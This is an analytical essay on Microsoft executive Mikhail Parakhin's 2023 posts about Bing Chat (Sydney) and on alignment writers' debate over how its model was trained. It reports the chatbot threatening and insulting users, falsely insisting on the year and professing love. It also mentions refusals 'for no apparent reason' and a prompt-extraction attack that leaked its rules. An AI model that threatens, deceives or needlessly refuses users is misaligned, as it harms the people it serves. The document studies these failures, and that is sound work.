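# Mikhail Parakhin's public posts as evidence about Bing Chat and deployed language models

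## Bing Chat, Mikhail Parakhin and the record of his posts

Bing Chat was a chatbot that Microsoft added to its Bing search engine in February 2023. It ran on a language model from OpenAI and drew on live web results to answer questions. Within days, users were posting screenshots in which it argued with, insulted and occasionally threatened them. It often called itself Sydney, Microsoft's internal code name for it. Mikhail Parakhin, the Microsoft executive in charge of Bing, answered many users directly on Twitter (now X). Microsoft said little at the time about how it had trained the chatbot, so people who work on AI alignment, the problem of getting AI systems to do what their makers intend, have relied heavily on his replies.

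### The launch and the first weeks

Microsoft (2023) announced the new Bing on 7 February as a limited preview. Anyone could try a few sample queries, but full access required joining a waitlist. Microsoft promised to expand the preview to millions of people in the coming weeks. It called the underlying OpenAI model "more powerful than ChatGPT" but did not name it until March, when it confirmed that the model was an early version of GPT-4. The announcement also introduced the name Prometheus for Microsoft's "proprietary way of working with the OpenAI model". By that definition, Prometheus is a set of techniques, but Parakhin and most people since have used the name for the model itself.

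On 15 February the alignment researcher Evan Hubinger gathered some of the screenshots in a post titled *Bing Chat is blatantly, aggressively misaligned* on LessWrong, a forum for much of the discussion of AI risk. In one example, a user who had published the chatbot's confidential rules asked what it thought of him. It looked him up on the web, called him a potential threat and told him, "My rules are more important than not harming you." In another, someone asked where the new *Avatar* film was showing. The chatbot insisted that the year was still 2022, even when corrected, and told the user, "You have not been a good user." This example is harder to attribute to provocation than the first, because the user only wanted to see a film.

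The chatbot also had problems before its launch. Semafor's *Early testers reported problems with Microsoft's rogue chatbot Sydney* describes a Microsoft forum post from the previous year, when the company was testing the chatbot in India. In it, a user said the chatbot had told her she was "irrelevant and doomed". Another user wrote that Microsoft should remove the bot or fix it completely. The customer service representative on the forum did not seem to know what either of them was talking about. Microsoft told Semafor that it had begun testing a chat feature in India, on earlier models, in late 2020.

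### What Parakhin ran, and what he could know

Parakhin worked at Microsoft from 2007 to 2014, according to GeekWire, and then left for Yandex, the Russian search company. MediaPost's *Microsoft Bing Search And Microsoft Advertising Lead Steps Down, Confirmed* reports that he was a director there from March 2014 and chief technology officer from May 2015 to August 2019. He returned to Microsoft in 2019. BetaKit's *Shopify taps Microsoft executive Mikhail Parakhin as its new CTO* lists three later titles from his LinkedIn page: corporate vice-president of technology, president of web experiences, and CEO of advertising and web services.

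He held the last of these when Sydney made the news. "CEO" here means the head of a business unit (Satya Nadella ran the company), although trade journalists often shortened the title to "CEO of Bing". MediaPost's *Bing Chat Could Replace Answers In Search* wrongly gives September 2022 as the date he joined from Yandex. He had already signed a post on Microsoft's own blog as President, Web Experiences, in July of that year. The error matters a little, because someone five months into the job would be a poor witness to the years of testing in India.

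In a 2026 podcast interview, Latent Space's *Shopify's AI Phase Transition*, Parakhin recalled running a unit that included "Windows and Edge and Bing and ads". But he took on Windows only in September 2023, seven months after the Bing Chat launch, when Microsoft put him in charge of a new Windows and Web Experiences team, according to Neowin's *Microsoft's Windows and Surface teams are now both lead by Pavan Davuluri*.

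In March 2024 Microsoft hired Mustafa Suleyman, a co-founder of the AI company DeepMind, to run its consumer AI work, and moved Parakhin and his whole team under him (Microsoft, 2024). About a week later Parakhin gave up the Bing and advertising roles. He had "decided to explore new roles", according to an internal memo quoted in Search Engine Land's *Mikhail Parakhin, head of Microsoft Bing Search and Microsoft Advertising steps down*. Later that year he became chief technology officer of the e-commerce company Shopify. In October 2026, *Shopify CTO Mikhail Parakhin to depart after two years* (Scott, 2026) reported that he was leaving that post and would stay on as an adviser. He was therefore a serving Microsoft executive with a product to defend when he wrote about Sydney in 2023, and has been a former one in his comments since 2024.

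Someone in Parakhin's job could know at first hand about the decisions on when to ship, how long to let a conversation run and which modes to offer. He could also know how much computing power the service had and how much each extra call to the model would add to the waiting time. Complaints would reach him too, though probably as summaries from his staff, which can miss a couple of angry posts on a support forum.

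Parakhin's posts are weaker evidence about the model's original training, because OpenAI did it. According to Microsoft's launch announcement, OpenAI had trained its models on Microsoft's computing infrastructure, and the two companies were now optimising them for Bing. Microsoft could then train the model further, and Parakhin would be a good witness to that work. For the earlier training, he depended on what OpenAI told Microsoft, which may not have been much. The Wall Street Journal reported in 2023 that a few teams at Microsoft could see the code and weights of OpenAI's models, while most employees had to treat them like any outside vendor's product. The group building Bing Chat was an obvious candidate for access, but weights, the numbers that make up a trained model, don't include a record of how they were produced.

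### Base models, fine-tuning, RLHF and system prompts

Most of the argument over Parakhin's posts is about which kinds of training the model had received before its public release. A sample question from Microsoft's launch announcement can serve as an example: "Will the Ikea Klippan loveseat fit into my 2019 Honda Odyssey?"

A **base model** only continues text. Developers train it on an enormous amount of writing, adjusting its weights so that, at each point, it gives a higher probability to the token (a word or piece of a word) that actually came next. In symbols, training lowers the sum of −log p(xₜ | x₁, …, xₜ₋₁) over all the text, where xₜ is the token at position t. Given the loveseat question, such a model will produce whatever plausibly follows a question like that on the web, which could be an answer, a second question about a different sofa, or advice to buy a tape measure. If the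 text so far is a quarrel, the model will most likely continue the quarrel.

**Fine-tuning** continues the same kind of training on a much smaller, more carefully chosen set of texts, here example dialogues. Developers might include the loveseat question followed by a polite reply that gives the length of the sofa and the depth of the van's cargo space. After enough of these examples, the model treats a question as something to answer. But it has learned only by imitation, and nobody has shown it a bad answer marked as bad. In a situation unlike any of the examples, such as the twentieth round of an argument about what year it is, the model may start to behave like the base model again. Some researchers also use "fine-tuning" for any further training, including RLHF, which has added confusion to the debate about Sydney.

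**RLHF**, reinforcement learning from human feedback, trains a model on answers it writes itself. Suppose the model produces three replies to the loveseat question: a confident yes with no reasons, a comparison of the two measurements, and a remark that the question is stupid. People rank them. A second model, the reward model, learns to give each reply a score r that predicts the rankings, usually on the assumption that people prefer reply A to reply B with probability 1/(1 + exp(r(B) − r(A))). The developers then train the chatbot to write replies that score highly, normally with a penalty for differing too much from the model they started with. Unlike imitation, RLHF can directly discourage bad behaviour. If raters mark rude replies low, the model becomes less likely to be rude. This is why people wanted to know whether Sydney had gone through RLHF. Gwern Branwen, a pseudonymous writer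 on AI, argued that it had not.

A **system prompt** is a block of instructions that the operator places before the conversation, and it involves no training. The model reads the instructions and the user's words as one continuous text. When someone asked Bing Chat about the loveseat, the model would have had the operator's rules in front of it, probably some search results about sofas and minivans, and then the question. Willison (2023) published a few of the rules two days after the launch, from text that a user named Kevin Liu had got the chatbot to produce. One rule reads, "Sydney does not disclose the internal alias". People still dispute how complete and how genuine that text is, since a language model can invent rules as fluently as it can recite them. An operator can rewrite a system prompt in minutes, whereas new weights take a training run, so an overnight change in a chatbot is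 more likely to come from a new prompt than from new training, unless the operator already had another trained model ready.

### How the posts survive

Parakhin gave his account of all this a sentence or two at a time, mostly in replies to other people's tweets. The search trade press noticed him early and liked him. Barry Schwartz, who covered his departure for Search Engine Land, wrote that he "loved how transparent and accessible Parakhin was with the industry". Trade reports are useful because they include dates. Search Engine Roundtable's *Microsoft Bing's CEO* (2023) quoted him on 23 March saying that Google's rival chatbot Bard was "pretty far behind", and Search Engine Roundtable's *Bing* (2023) quoted him on 29 August telling a user that new features reached all countries at the same time. But these journalists wrote for people who buy advertising and optimise websites, and they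 mostly passed over his remarks about training and prompts, which alignment researchers care about most.

These replies by Parakhin survive mainly because Branwen copied them into a comment under Hubinger's post. Branwen judged from the view counts that hardly anyone had noticed them. Many readers have seen Parakhin's words only in this compilation, which is an odd source to rely on. Branwen shortened the replies, put other users' questions in brackets, and sorted the result by subject instead of by time. He also added his own commentary between the quotations, most of it scathing, and dated only one post.

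Readers can mistake Branwen's commentary for what Parakhin wrote. Branwen introduces one reply by saying that the leaked system prompts are fake, but Parakhin's words were that "the real prompt would have some few-shots", meaning sample exchanges that show the model how to answer. This implies that the leaks were incomplete, not that anyone made them up. Branwen softened his wording when another commenter objected.

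Parakhin also wrote a number of replies to screenshots of alarming chats, which Branwen said he left out because they all made the same point, that the user got what they had prompted for. Branwen may have been right about that. But the replies showed how the head of the product reacted to its worst behaviour, and the compilation reduces them to one sarcastic sentence.

It is possible to put dates on some of the posts from other evidence:

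| Subject of the post | Date | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| No complaints in earlier test markets | 19 February 2023 | Semafor places it on "last Sunday" |
| Poll on raising the five-turn limit | 17 to 21 February 2023 | Microsoft had that limit in force only on those days |
| Selector for chat modes reaching 90% of users | 1 March 2023 | Branwen's own note |
| Bard "pretty far behind" | By 23 March 2023 | Search Engine Roundtable |
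| Features released in all countries at once | By 29 August 2023 | Search Engine Roundtable |

The first row concerns Parakhin's claim that Sydney had run in several markets for a year with "literally zero negative feedback of this type". The Indian forum posts contradict him, and Semafor reports that he later acknowledged his team had apparently missed some cases. Branwen's compilation includes the claim but not the acknowledgement, although Branwen was still adding posts in March, after the Semafor article came out. The acknowledgement survives only in paraphrase, and its date is not given.

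Several posts that are important in the alignment debate can't be dated exactly, because their originals haven't been traced and no press report fixes their dates. They include the posts saying that the first Sydney ran on Turing-Megatron, an older language model from Microsoft and the chipmaker Nvidia, and that long conversations confused the model about who had said what, as well as the remark about few-shot examples and the description of Microsoft's changes to OpenAI's model. The Turing-Megatron reply appears in the compilation as part of the same exchange as the post of 19 February, so it probably dates from that day or soon after, provided that Branwen kept the exchange in order. For the others, the best available estimate is between the launch and early March 2023.

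Branwen's comment also opens with a tip from an anonymous source, who told him that the model was not GPT-4 and that Parakhin was responsible for rushing the launch. The source was wrong about GPT-4. No named source backs the claim about Parakhin, and nothing in his posts supports it.

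## What Parakhin told users in 2023 and what Microsoft said officially

Microsoft's Bing team published at least four posts about the chatbot's behaviour between 15 February and about 1 March 2023, while Parakhin was answering users on Twitter. Parakhin usually described fixes before the company did, though the company was usually first to admit the faults.

| Subject | Microsoft's blog | Parakhin on Twitter |
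|---|---|---|
| Long chats confuse the model | 15 February | 18 to 21 February, possibly earlier |
| Weak answers about sport | 15 February | 18 February |
| Choice between creative and precise answers | 15 February (idea), 21 February (tests planned) | 28 February (final version chosen), 1 March (90% of users have it) |
| Cap of five turns | 17 February | Poll between 17 and 21 February |
| Cap of six turns | 21 February | Shortly before, as something possible "soon" |
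| Labels to separate speakers | No mention | 18 to 21 February (planned), 24 February (released) |
| Fewer needless refusals | About 1 March | 28 February |

### Long conversations

Microsoft's *The new Bing & Edge – Learning from our first week*, the review of 15 February, opened by reporting that 71% of users had given the AI-powered answers a thumbs up. Microsoft also admitted that in sessions of 15 or more questions, Bing could become repetitive or be provoked into replies outside its "designed tone". It suggested two causes: long sessions could confuse the model about which questions it was answering, and the model sometimes copied the user's tone. Microsoft added that this took "a lot of prompting", so most people wouldn't run into it.

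Parakhin gave a more specific explanation when he apologised to one user: there was "a tagging issue and it is confused who said what", so the model was "just continuing the pattern: someone is arguing, most likely it will continue". He said refreshing the chat would solve it. He gave another version to Simon Willison, who published it in *Thoughts and impressions of AI-assisted search from Bing* (2023). Parakhin said that if a user wrote "super-rude or strange statements" for several turns, the model "starts predicting what user would say next instead of replying".

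Suppose someone standing outside a museum asks the chatbot when it opens, then disputes its answer. Before each reply, the model receives the whole conversation as one text. If the labels marking the speakers are weak or missing, that text might read: "When does the museum open? It opens at ten. No, it's nine, I can see the sign. The website says ten. Then the website is wrong and so are you. I have given you accurate information. You are useless."

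The model has to produce whatever is likely to come next. The conversation is an argument, and arguments tend to continue. "You are the one who can't read a sign" would fit well, and so would "Just admit you're wrong", though that line would really be the user's. A patient apology is also possible, but very little in the last few sentences suggests one.

A simple formula separates the two things that are going wrong. The chance of a rude continuation is roughly

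p(rude) = p(user speaks next) × p(rude | user) + p(chatbot speaks next) × p(rude | chatbot).

In a hypothetical case, a user in this mood is rude 60% of the time and a well-trained chatbot 2% of the time. If clear labels make it 99% certain that the chatbot speaks next, the chance of rudeness is about 2.6%. If the labels make it only 50% certain, the chance is 31%. Once the chatbot has produced one insult, the 2% also goes up, because the conversation now contains a chatbot that insults people. Starting a new conversation removes the insult, which better labels can't do, and this is why Parakhin could recommend a refresh.

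OnMSFT's *Major quality improvement coming to the new Bing this week* (2023) collected Parakhin's posts from around 18 February. In them he named the two changes he was most excited about: a larger context size, which would let the model take in more text at once, and a new "response tagging system". He gave Thursday 23 February as the date. According to gHacks' *Bing Chat AI's new tagging system improves interactions significantly* (2023), he confirmed on Friday 24 February that tagging had reached everyone and said that it let the model "disambiguate between different parts of the context". Those parts include the user's words, the chatbot's own words and the search results.

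gHacks concluded that the chatbot should no longer confuse its own words with the user's. That was optimistic, since neither Parakhin nor Microsoft published any before-and-after measurements. Microsoft did report about a week later that it had changed some behaviours that made replies "appear defensive or adversarial", but by then it had also changed the prompt, so the improvement can't be credited to the labels alone.

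Parakhin's explanation works well for how quarrels get worse but is less convincing about how they start. He called the rude-user trick a "vector of attack", and Microsoft wrote of people who "provoked" the model, but neither description fits the user who asked about *Avatar*.

Confusion over speakers also doesn't explain the most famous conversation, in which Bing Chat told the New York Times columnist Kevin Roose that it loved him. *How to Understand Large Language Models through Improv* (McGregor, 2023) compares the chatbot to an improvising actor, who accepts whatever premise a partner offers and builds on it. Roose was friendly throughout the passages that McGregor discusses. He brought up Carl Jung's idea of a "shadow self" and asked the chatbot to be as unfiltered as possible, and it responded with a list of forbidden wishes. McGregor also tested ChatGPT by telling it never to reply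 with the phrase "two bits". It agreed, but when he typed "Shave and a haircut...", it finished the jingle. ChatGPT could do this without mistaking McGregor's words for its own, because a strong enough pattern can override an instruction even when it is clear who is speaking.

Still, Parakhin explained more than his colleagues did. Kevin Scott, Microsoft's chief technology officer, told Roose that he didn't know why the chatbot had declared its love, according to the copy of the article in the AI Incident Database. In general, he said, teasing a model down a "hallucinatory path" takes it further from reality. That describes what happened but doesn't explain it, whereas Parakhin named a defect that engineers could fix.

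### Limits on turns

On 17 February Microsoft capped Bing Chat at five turns per conversation and 50 per day, where a turn is one question and its reply. Microsoft's *The new Bing & Edge – Updates to Chat* justified the cap with usage data showing that the vast majority of people found their answers within five turns and that only about 1% of conversations had 50 or more messages. Four days later, in *The new Bing and Edge – Increasing Limits on Chat Sessions*, Microsoft said it had set the cap in response to "a handful of cases" in which long sessions confused the model.

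These two statements are hard to reconcile. At 1%, every 100,000 conversations would include 1,000 with at least 50 messages. If Microsoft was counting both questions and replies, each of those had at least 25 questions, well past the 15 at which it had said trouble could begin. Most of them may have been pleasant, but it's hard to see how Microsoft could know that only a handful had gone wrong, unless it was counting only those reported in newspapers.

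When a user called the forced restarts "a fix of a sort", Parakhin replied that capping conversations was "Not the best way" but "just the fastest". He said that most people used the chatbot for one to three turns and that his team had only recently discovered how it drifted in long conversations. Brad Smith, Microsoft's president, was more upbeat in CBS News' *The new world of AI chatbots like ChatGPT*, broadcast in March: "We were able to fix the problem in 24 hours." He said part of the fix was limiting the number of questions and the length of conversations. Parakhin had described this measure as a stopgap, and it prevented long conversations without correcting how the model behaved in them.

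Microsoft's announcement of the cap left out a second restriction. Willison noticed aggressive filters that ended a conversation if someone encouraged Bing to talk about its opinions or feelings. In its posts about the caps, Microsoft mentioned only confusion, but Parakhin seems to have also wanted the restrictions to protect against jailbreaks, which are prompts that get a model to ignore its rules. In one undated reply, he called something, apparently the limits, a "short-term mitigation" that Microsoft would relax "once jailbreak protection is hardened".

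Parakhin then asked his followers whether to change the limits. Of 64 voters, none wanted to keep five turns and 50 requests a day, four (6.3%) chose six turns and 60 requests, and 94% wanted more. People who follow a Bing executive and answer his polls are likely to want more Bing, so this is poor evidence about users in general. He admitted it was "only 64 people", but said the sentiment was clear and six and 60 was probably possible soon. Microsoft adopted those limits on 21 February. His team had probably settled on them already, since he had offered them as an option in the poll.

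His most useful remarks here were about computing capacity, which the official posts on the limits didn't discuss. He wrote that the main problem was people changing the subject while the model was still trying to continue the old conversation. Microsoft could have used a second model call after every message to check whether the user had moved on, and cleared the earlier text if so. If each check took a tenth as much computation as a reply, the same machines could handle about 9% fewer turns. Parakhin wrote that more capacity for each conversation meant a "longer wait on waitlist for people". Microsoft had promised to let millions of people in, and it needed the same hardware to do that and to improve the chatbot's behaviour.

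He was still making this point seven months later, when the cap was 30 turns. Search Engine Roundtable quoted his post of 22 September: "Nobody hits 30, like, seriously." He wrote that the limit now served mostly to slow down bots and remind people to start a new conversation. Microsoft could automate the reminder, "but then it's an extra model call - slower". In September he had no scandal to explain away, which makes the cost argument more believable. "Nobody" is probably an exaggeration, since 1% of conversations had reached 50 messages in February.

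### Creativity and accuracy

Parakhin's best-known remark from this period is "Hallucinations = creativity", which Willison reposted on 24 February. A hallucination is a false or unsupported statement that a model presents as fact. Parakhin reasoned that the model always looks for the most probable continuation of the text, using all the data it has. The result is often correct, but "sometimes people have never produced continuations like this", and then the model has to generate something new.

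When a user asks a chatbot for a limerick about a museum's boiler, it makes one up, and the user is happy with it. If the user asks what year the museum installed the boiler, which no website records, the chatbot may make up a year in the same way and mislead the user.

Parakhin said that Microsoft could "clamp down on hallucinations", but that the result was "super-boring". The chatbot would answer "I don't know" all the time, or only read out search results, which were sometimes wrong. He said his team could make Bing interesting or grounded, but to his surprise it was "super-hard to get both".

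A user suggested letting people set the temperature, and Parakhin answered that the new control was "Not the temperature, exactly". Temperature controls how often a model picks less likely words. If the model gives token i a score zᵢ, the token's probability is proportional to exp(zᵢ/T), where T is the temperature. With two candidates scoring 2 and 1, the model picks the first about 73% of the time at T = 1 and 98% of the time at T = 0.25. A low temperature makes answers more predictable, but it can't make them true. If the year the model ranks as most likely for the boiler is wrong, a lower temperature makes it give that wrong year more consistently.

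Parakhin's equation is too simple. Willison pointed out that even a summary requires new material, because leaving out details means replacing them with something else. That supports Parakhin to the extent that nobody can ban novelty from a useful chatbot. But a good summary reports old facts in new words, so it is both inventive and accurate. Parakhin partly conceded this when he wrote that the tone of voice was missing and that the chatbot "shouldn't sound so confident" when it was guessing. A guess is much less harmful when the chatbot marks it as one, and the chatbot can do that without becoming boring.

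Microsoft responded by letting users choose how Bing Chat answered. In its first-week review, it had said it was considering a toggle for "precision vs creativity" and planned to give the model four times as much source material for factual questions. By 21 February the toggle had become a choice of three tones, which went live on 1 March, according to Search Engine Roundtable. Microsoft described Precise as shorter and more focused on search, Creative as longer and more descriptive, and Balanced as somewhere in between.

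In his announcement, which TechRadar (2023) reproduced, Parakhin wrote that he preferred Creative but that Precise was "much more factual". Microsoft's description didn't mention this difference, so anyone who had read only that description would have thought they were choosing a writing style. This is probably the most practical information in all his posts.

Parakhin said the modes also used different prompts and "differently fine-tuned and RLHFed models", a phrase that Branwen later used as evidence about Sydney's training. In mid-March he added that Creative had a larger context and would probably always be somewhat slower, while Balanced was meant for maximum speed.

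He explained what the chatbot said about itself in the same way. In a reply that OnMSFT collected, he wrote that it had no "self" and that Microsoft hadn't given it a backstory, so on this subject it "hallucinates wildly" and was easy to lead. That is a good reason not to read Sydney's confessions as reports of anything. His other defence, that such questions weren't "the intended usage scenario", is weaker. The rules that users extracted from the chatbot, which McGregor reprinted, include instructions on how to introduce itself and an order not to reveal its alias. If these rules are even roughly genuine, someone at Microsoft expected people to ask the chatbot who it was.

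### Patches and their limits

When a user posted a picture of a successful attack on the prompt and asked if it was legitimate, Parakhin replied, "Not anymore :-)". He added that the teenager in him thought it was "cool the way they are hacking it", but the manager in him worried that "we will never get improvements out" if the team was "distracted with closing loopholes like this".

Parakhin had a point, because attacks can be worded in endless ways, and an engineer blocking one of them can't spend that time on other work. But he counted blocking attacks as a distraction from improving the chatbot, when making it harder for strangers to talk the chatbot out of its rules also improves it.

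Parakhin said his team did try to find and fix such problems. They set Bing up "to break itself", then mitigated the faults this exposed. He volunteered two weaknesses of the method: the model was less creative than real users, and it was "very nice by default". The second largely explains why Sydney's hostility surprised him, since a polite model was unlikely to send the long run of rude messages that could provoke it.

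Patches couldn't fix some faults. One user complained of "mode collapse", meaning that Bing kept returning to the same few jokes. Parakhin said that this and another complaint were "not bugs per se" but problems with the model, which "we can't fix" quickly and which required gradually improving the model itself. Smith's 24-hour repair concerned different behaviour, so the two men weren't contradicting each other, but anyone who heard only Smith would have overestimated how easily these systems could be fixed. Microsoft could change a cap, a filter or a prompt in a day, but this didn't change what the model had learned.

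On 24 February Parakhin promised "Prompt v96", which he expected that day or the next. It would change the tone of voice and relax some constraints, and he joked that "we iterated on prompts a lot". Willison took this as support for his hunch that a prompt controlled much of Bing's behaviour. On 28 February Parakhin said that v96 was in production, with fewer refusals "for no apparent reason" and fewer hallucinations, according to Gizmodo (2023). Tagging had also arrived about a day after his target. He was a fairly reliable guide to what Microsoft was about to ship, though his dates could be off by a few days.

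### Testing on the public

Parakhin repeated the company line on the need to develop Bing Chat with real users. Microsoft wrote in its first-week review that this kind of development "can't be done solely in the lab", and Scott told Roose that such things would be "impossible to discover in the lab". Parakhin wrote that it was important "to iterate together with real users, not in the lab!"

A public release can reveal problems that ordinary testing misses. If nearly everyone stops after three turns, ordinary testing will rarely reach the twentieth. Thousands of strangers will also try things that neither a team nor Parakhin's polite self-testing model would think of. The public benefited too. Willison found the chatbot "really good" once he had access, and said he was beginning to understand why Microsoft had launched it despite the risks.

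But "impossible" can't be right, because by Microsoft's own account the fault appeared when someone kept provoking the model for 15 questions or more. A few paid testers could have done that in an afternoon. On 21 February, Microsoft said more carefully that such sessions were "not something we would typically find with internal testing". That is believable, but it describes how Microsoft tested, and Microsoft could have tested differently. Public testing also depends on someone reading the complaints. Willison suspected that the Indian forum thread never reached the right people because it was too strange for anyone to pass on.

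Members of the public in more than 169 countries were doing the testing. Willison worried that readers would absorb small invented facts without noticing. He was happy to use the technology himself, so he was uncomfortable with the thought that it was too dangerous for ordinary people, and he wanted real research on how quickly people learn to distrust it. On LessWrong, *Bing chat is the AI fire alarm* concluded from the cap that Microsoft was cutting conversations off because it had no better way to control the model. Parakhin's "just the fastest" more or less confirms this for the week of the cap. He had a better fix for the confusion over speakers on the way, but Microsoft had launched without it.

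Microsoft could have tested long conversations outside the laboratory without opening them to everyone in the preview. It could evidently give different users different versions, because it held back 10% of them as a control group when it released the mode selector. It could have started with a five-turn cap, which by its own figures would have bothered few people, and exempted a small group of volunteers who knew what to expect. Instead, it allowed everyone in the preview to have long conversations for ten days before imposing the cap.

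## How alignment writers used the posts to infer how Sydney was trained

In a February 2023 comment under Hubinger's post, Branwen suggested that Sydney behaved as it did because it was a GPT-4 model that Microsoft had hurriedly fine-tuned on sample dialogues, without the RLHF that OpenAI had given ChatGPT. He later softened this to "little or no" RLHF. Branwen told another commenter that he had never used Bing Chat, so he relied on other people's screenshots, press reports and, before long, Parakhin's posts.

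He thought Microsoft and OpenAI shared as little as they could, so OpenAI was unlikely to give Microsoft the user feedback and paid ratings it had spent years collecting. Microsoft would then have needed its own RLHF system in the two and a half months between the releases of ChatGPT and Bing Chat, while Nadella was pushing to beat Google. He considered fine-tuning far easier, and Microsoft had plenty of old chatbot conversations to use.

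The deadline was less tight than this suggests. Branwen admitted in a footnote that Nadella had described seeing the model the previous summer, which gives Microsoft about six months. Parakhin wrote that the first Sydney ran on Turing-Megatron and that the rest was "gradual iterations", from which Branwen concluded that Microsoft had put an OpenAI model into an existing chatbot project. This helps the argument by making the old dialogues more plausible as training data, but hurts it by implying that the team had been at work for much longer than ten weeks.

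### What the hypothesis predicts

Sydney often repeated itself, as base models do. If a text already contains the same sentence twice, a third appearance becomes more likely, as in the chorus of a song. A base model that starts repeating itself therefore tends to keep doing so. Human raters dislike repetition, so RLHF would have discouraged it.

The hypothesis also predicts growing drift in long chats. A model that has only imitated good conversations has seen few examples of how to recover from a bad one. Each strange reply takes it further from anything in its training, which makes the next reply stranger. Branwen called this the DAgger problem, after a method for dealing with it. RLHF includes the model's own mistakes in its training, so the model has a chance to learn to recover.

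Suppose a chatbot has a 1% chance of going wrong at each turn. If it always recovers on the next turn, a 20-turn conversation will contain 0.2 bad replies on average. If it never recovers, the average is about 2. For a small error rate ε and T turns, the first chatbot averages εT bad replies and the second roughly εT²/2. Over five turns, the chatbot that never recovers averages only about 0.15. Capping the number of turns could therefore help a lot, although Branwen called it "a crude hack".

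Neither symptom is conclusive. Parakhin's explanation, that the model lost track of who was speaking, would produce drift with or without RLHF. Another commenter later pointed out that OpenAI's text-davinci-002 and an early version of Google's LaMDA didn't repeat themselves like this, though neither had gone through RLHF. Sydney's repetition may only show that Microsoft fine-tuned it badly. Branwen himself suggested that if Microsoft had received a model with RLHF and then fine-tuned it on dialogues, it might have accidentally undone most of the RLHF, leaving a model that could look from the outside just like one that never had any.

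One commenter suggested a test based on sycophancy, a model's tendency to flatter or agree with users at the expense of accuracy. In the commenter's experiments, some of OpenAI's models trained on human feedback were sycophantic, but none of its base models were. Sydney insulted users rather than agreeing with them, so to the commenter it looked more like a base model. Branwen rejected this argument, even though it supported his own theory. He replied that Sydney was polite until someone started an argument, and that he couldn't tell a moderately sycophantic model from one that wasn't by looking at screenshots people had chosen to share.

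The question mattered because RLHF was the main method AI companies had for making chatbots behave. If a model more powerful than ChatGPT had gone through RLHF and still threatened people, the method might be failing as models grew. If Microsoft had skipped RLHF, Sydney was an example of what happens without it. One commenter took this as good news. Branwen agreed that Sydney wasn't a failure of RLHF, but said users had already exposed the method's problems by breaking ChatGPT.

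### Evidence from Microsoft

In the launch presentation, Sarah Bird, who led Microsoft's responsible-AI engineering for the new models, said Microsoft was working with OpenAI to improve the model's behaviour "through fine-tuning". She said her team also had the model play a hostile user in thousands of conversations with Bing. The team turned linguists' guidelines for labelling conversations into instructions for the model, and revised them until its labels largely agreed with those of human experts. The model could then pick out the conversations in which Bing had behaved badly, and the team could make changes and test again.

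Branwen noticed that Bird didn't mention RLHF in her description of about 1,100 words. The omission is some evidence that Sydney lacked RLHF, since a talk about making a chatbot safe was an obvious place to mention it. But "fine-tuning" can include RLHF, as a commenter reminded him, and OpenAI's involvement doesn't fit well with his picture of a company holding everything back. He also seems to have misread Bird. He thought that a model that could generate thousands of violations automatically must lack RLHF, because jailbreaking ChatGPT had taken human ingenuity. But Bird called the conversations "potentially harmful" and was describing attempts, without saying how many succeeded.

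On 1 March, a user asked what the new mode selector changed, and Parakhin's answer included "differently fine-tuned and RLHFed models". Branwen took this to mean that some of the models had only had fine-tuning and others had had RLHF, and that Microsoft might not have used RLHF at all until then. He asked why Parakhin would otherwise single it out. But Parakhin could also have meant that every model had gone through both, with different data or in different amounts, which is the more natural reading because "differently" seems to apply to both words. Since the question was about the selector, he was probably comparing the modes with one another, and not with the chatbot Microsoft had launched.

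On either reading, Microsoft had at least one model with RLHF by 1 March, but the phrase doesn't show what it had on 7 February. The date is still awkward for Branwen's argument that Microsoft couldn't set up RLHF in ten weeks, because Microsoft was using RLHF three weeks after the launch. He suggested that OpenAI had supplied the new models. If so, OpenAI was willing to share the results of its RLHF after all, and it could have done so before the launch.

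Branwen ends his compilation by stressing "the complete absence of any reference to RL" in Parakhin's posts, even though the compilation includes a March post in which Parakhin refers to RL. Branwen may have added that post later and forgotten to change the ending.

Branwen also counted Parakhin's silence as evidence. He wrote that a Sydney manager on Twitter, evidently Parakhin, followed people who had shared the hypothesis and regularly corrected false claims, but hadn't disputed the hypothesis. The strength of this evidence depends on how likely Parakhin was to speak up if the hypothesis was false. Suppose a reader starts at 50% and assumes that Parakhin would stay silent if it was true. His silence raises the reader's estimate to 83% if he had an 80% chance of correcting a false hypothesis, but only to 56% if he had a 20% chance.

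The lower figure seems closer to the truth. Microsoft wouldn't even name the model until March, and a denial would have revealed something about how OpenAI had trained it. Parakhin may not have read the comment, since it was very long.

Some of his other posts are weak evidence against the hypothesis. He called the model "very nice by default", which doesn't sound like a raw base model, although polite sample dialogues could also have made it nice. He also accepted a user's complaint that Bing kept telling the same few jokes. Giving the same few answers is a familiar side effect of RLHF, but ordinary fine-tuning can also cause it.

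### GPT-4 and what Microsoft confirmed

People also disagreed about which model Microsoft was using. Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and frequent critic of AI companies, wrote in Communications of the ACM (2023) that he had assumed Bing Chat was more or less ChatGPT, including its RLHF, but with a newer model, which he called "GPT 3.6" and said might be GPT-4. Microsoft confirmed in March that the model was an early version of GPT-4, so these guesses can be checked.

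| Claim | Who made it | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Some kind of GPT-4 | Branwen, in his original comment | Right |
| Not GPT-4 | Anonymous source, to Branwen | Wrong |
| OpenAI's best model to date | Parakhin | Right about the model, perhaps generous about the version |
| Perhaps a GPT-3 with much more training | Branwen, after the tip | Wrong |
| Probably GPT-3.5, since its knowledge seemed to end in 2021 | A LessWrong commenter | Wrong |
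| "GPT 3.6", or maybe GPT-4 | Marcus | Half right |

Parakhin's description should have made people doubt the anonymous tip that the model wasn't GPT-4. Branwen did ask how a different model could be OpenAI's best, but he still abandoned his correct guess because of the tip. Parakhin also confirmed, accurately, that the model couldn't look at images. This misled readers because GPT-4 was rumoured to have that ability. Branwen saw it as possible evidence against GPT-4, though he noted that Microsoft might have switched the feature off.

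Branwen later added a note to his original comment saying that he had been right and that Sydney was now confirmed to be "a non-RLHFed GPT-4". Microsoft had confirmed only that it was GPT-4. For the claim about RLHF, Branwen relied on a Wall Street Journal report that OpenAI had warned Microsoft the model needed more training, but the report didn't specify that this meant RLHF. He had been more careful in his first response to Microsoft's announcement, where he wrote that OpenAI had "perhaps" handed over the model before any RLHF.

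The dates are better evidence of how much RLHF Sydney had. OpenAI said that GPT-4 finished training in August 2022 and that it then spent six months fine-tuning the model with human feedback. Microsoft said OpenAI had shared the model with it that summer, so its first copy can have had little of this fine-tuning. But OpenAI could have sent newer copies before February. The launch model probably had less RLHF than ChatGPT, but Microsoft's announcement doesn't show that it had none.

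### The leaked prompt

Sydney kept producing the same long list of rules, which included its code name and a date in 2022. Branwen's hypothesis included a guess that Microsoft had fine-tuned the model on this system prompt until it had more or less memorized it, which would make it unnecessary to include the prompt in every conversation. In that case, the leaked prompt was only the model's unreliable reproduction of text from its training.

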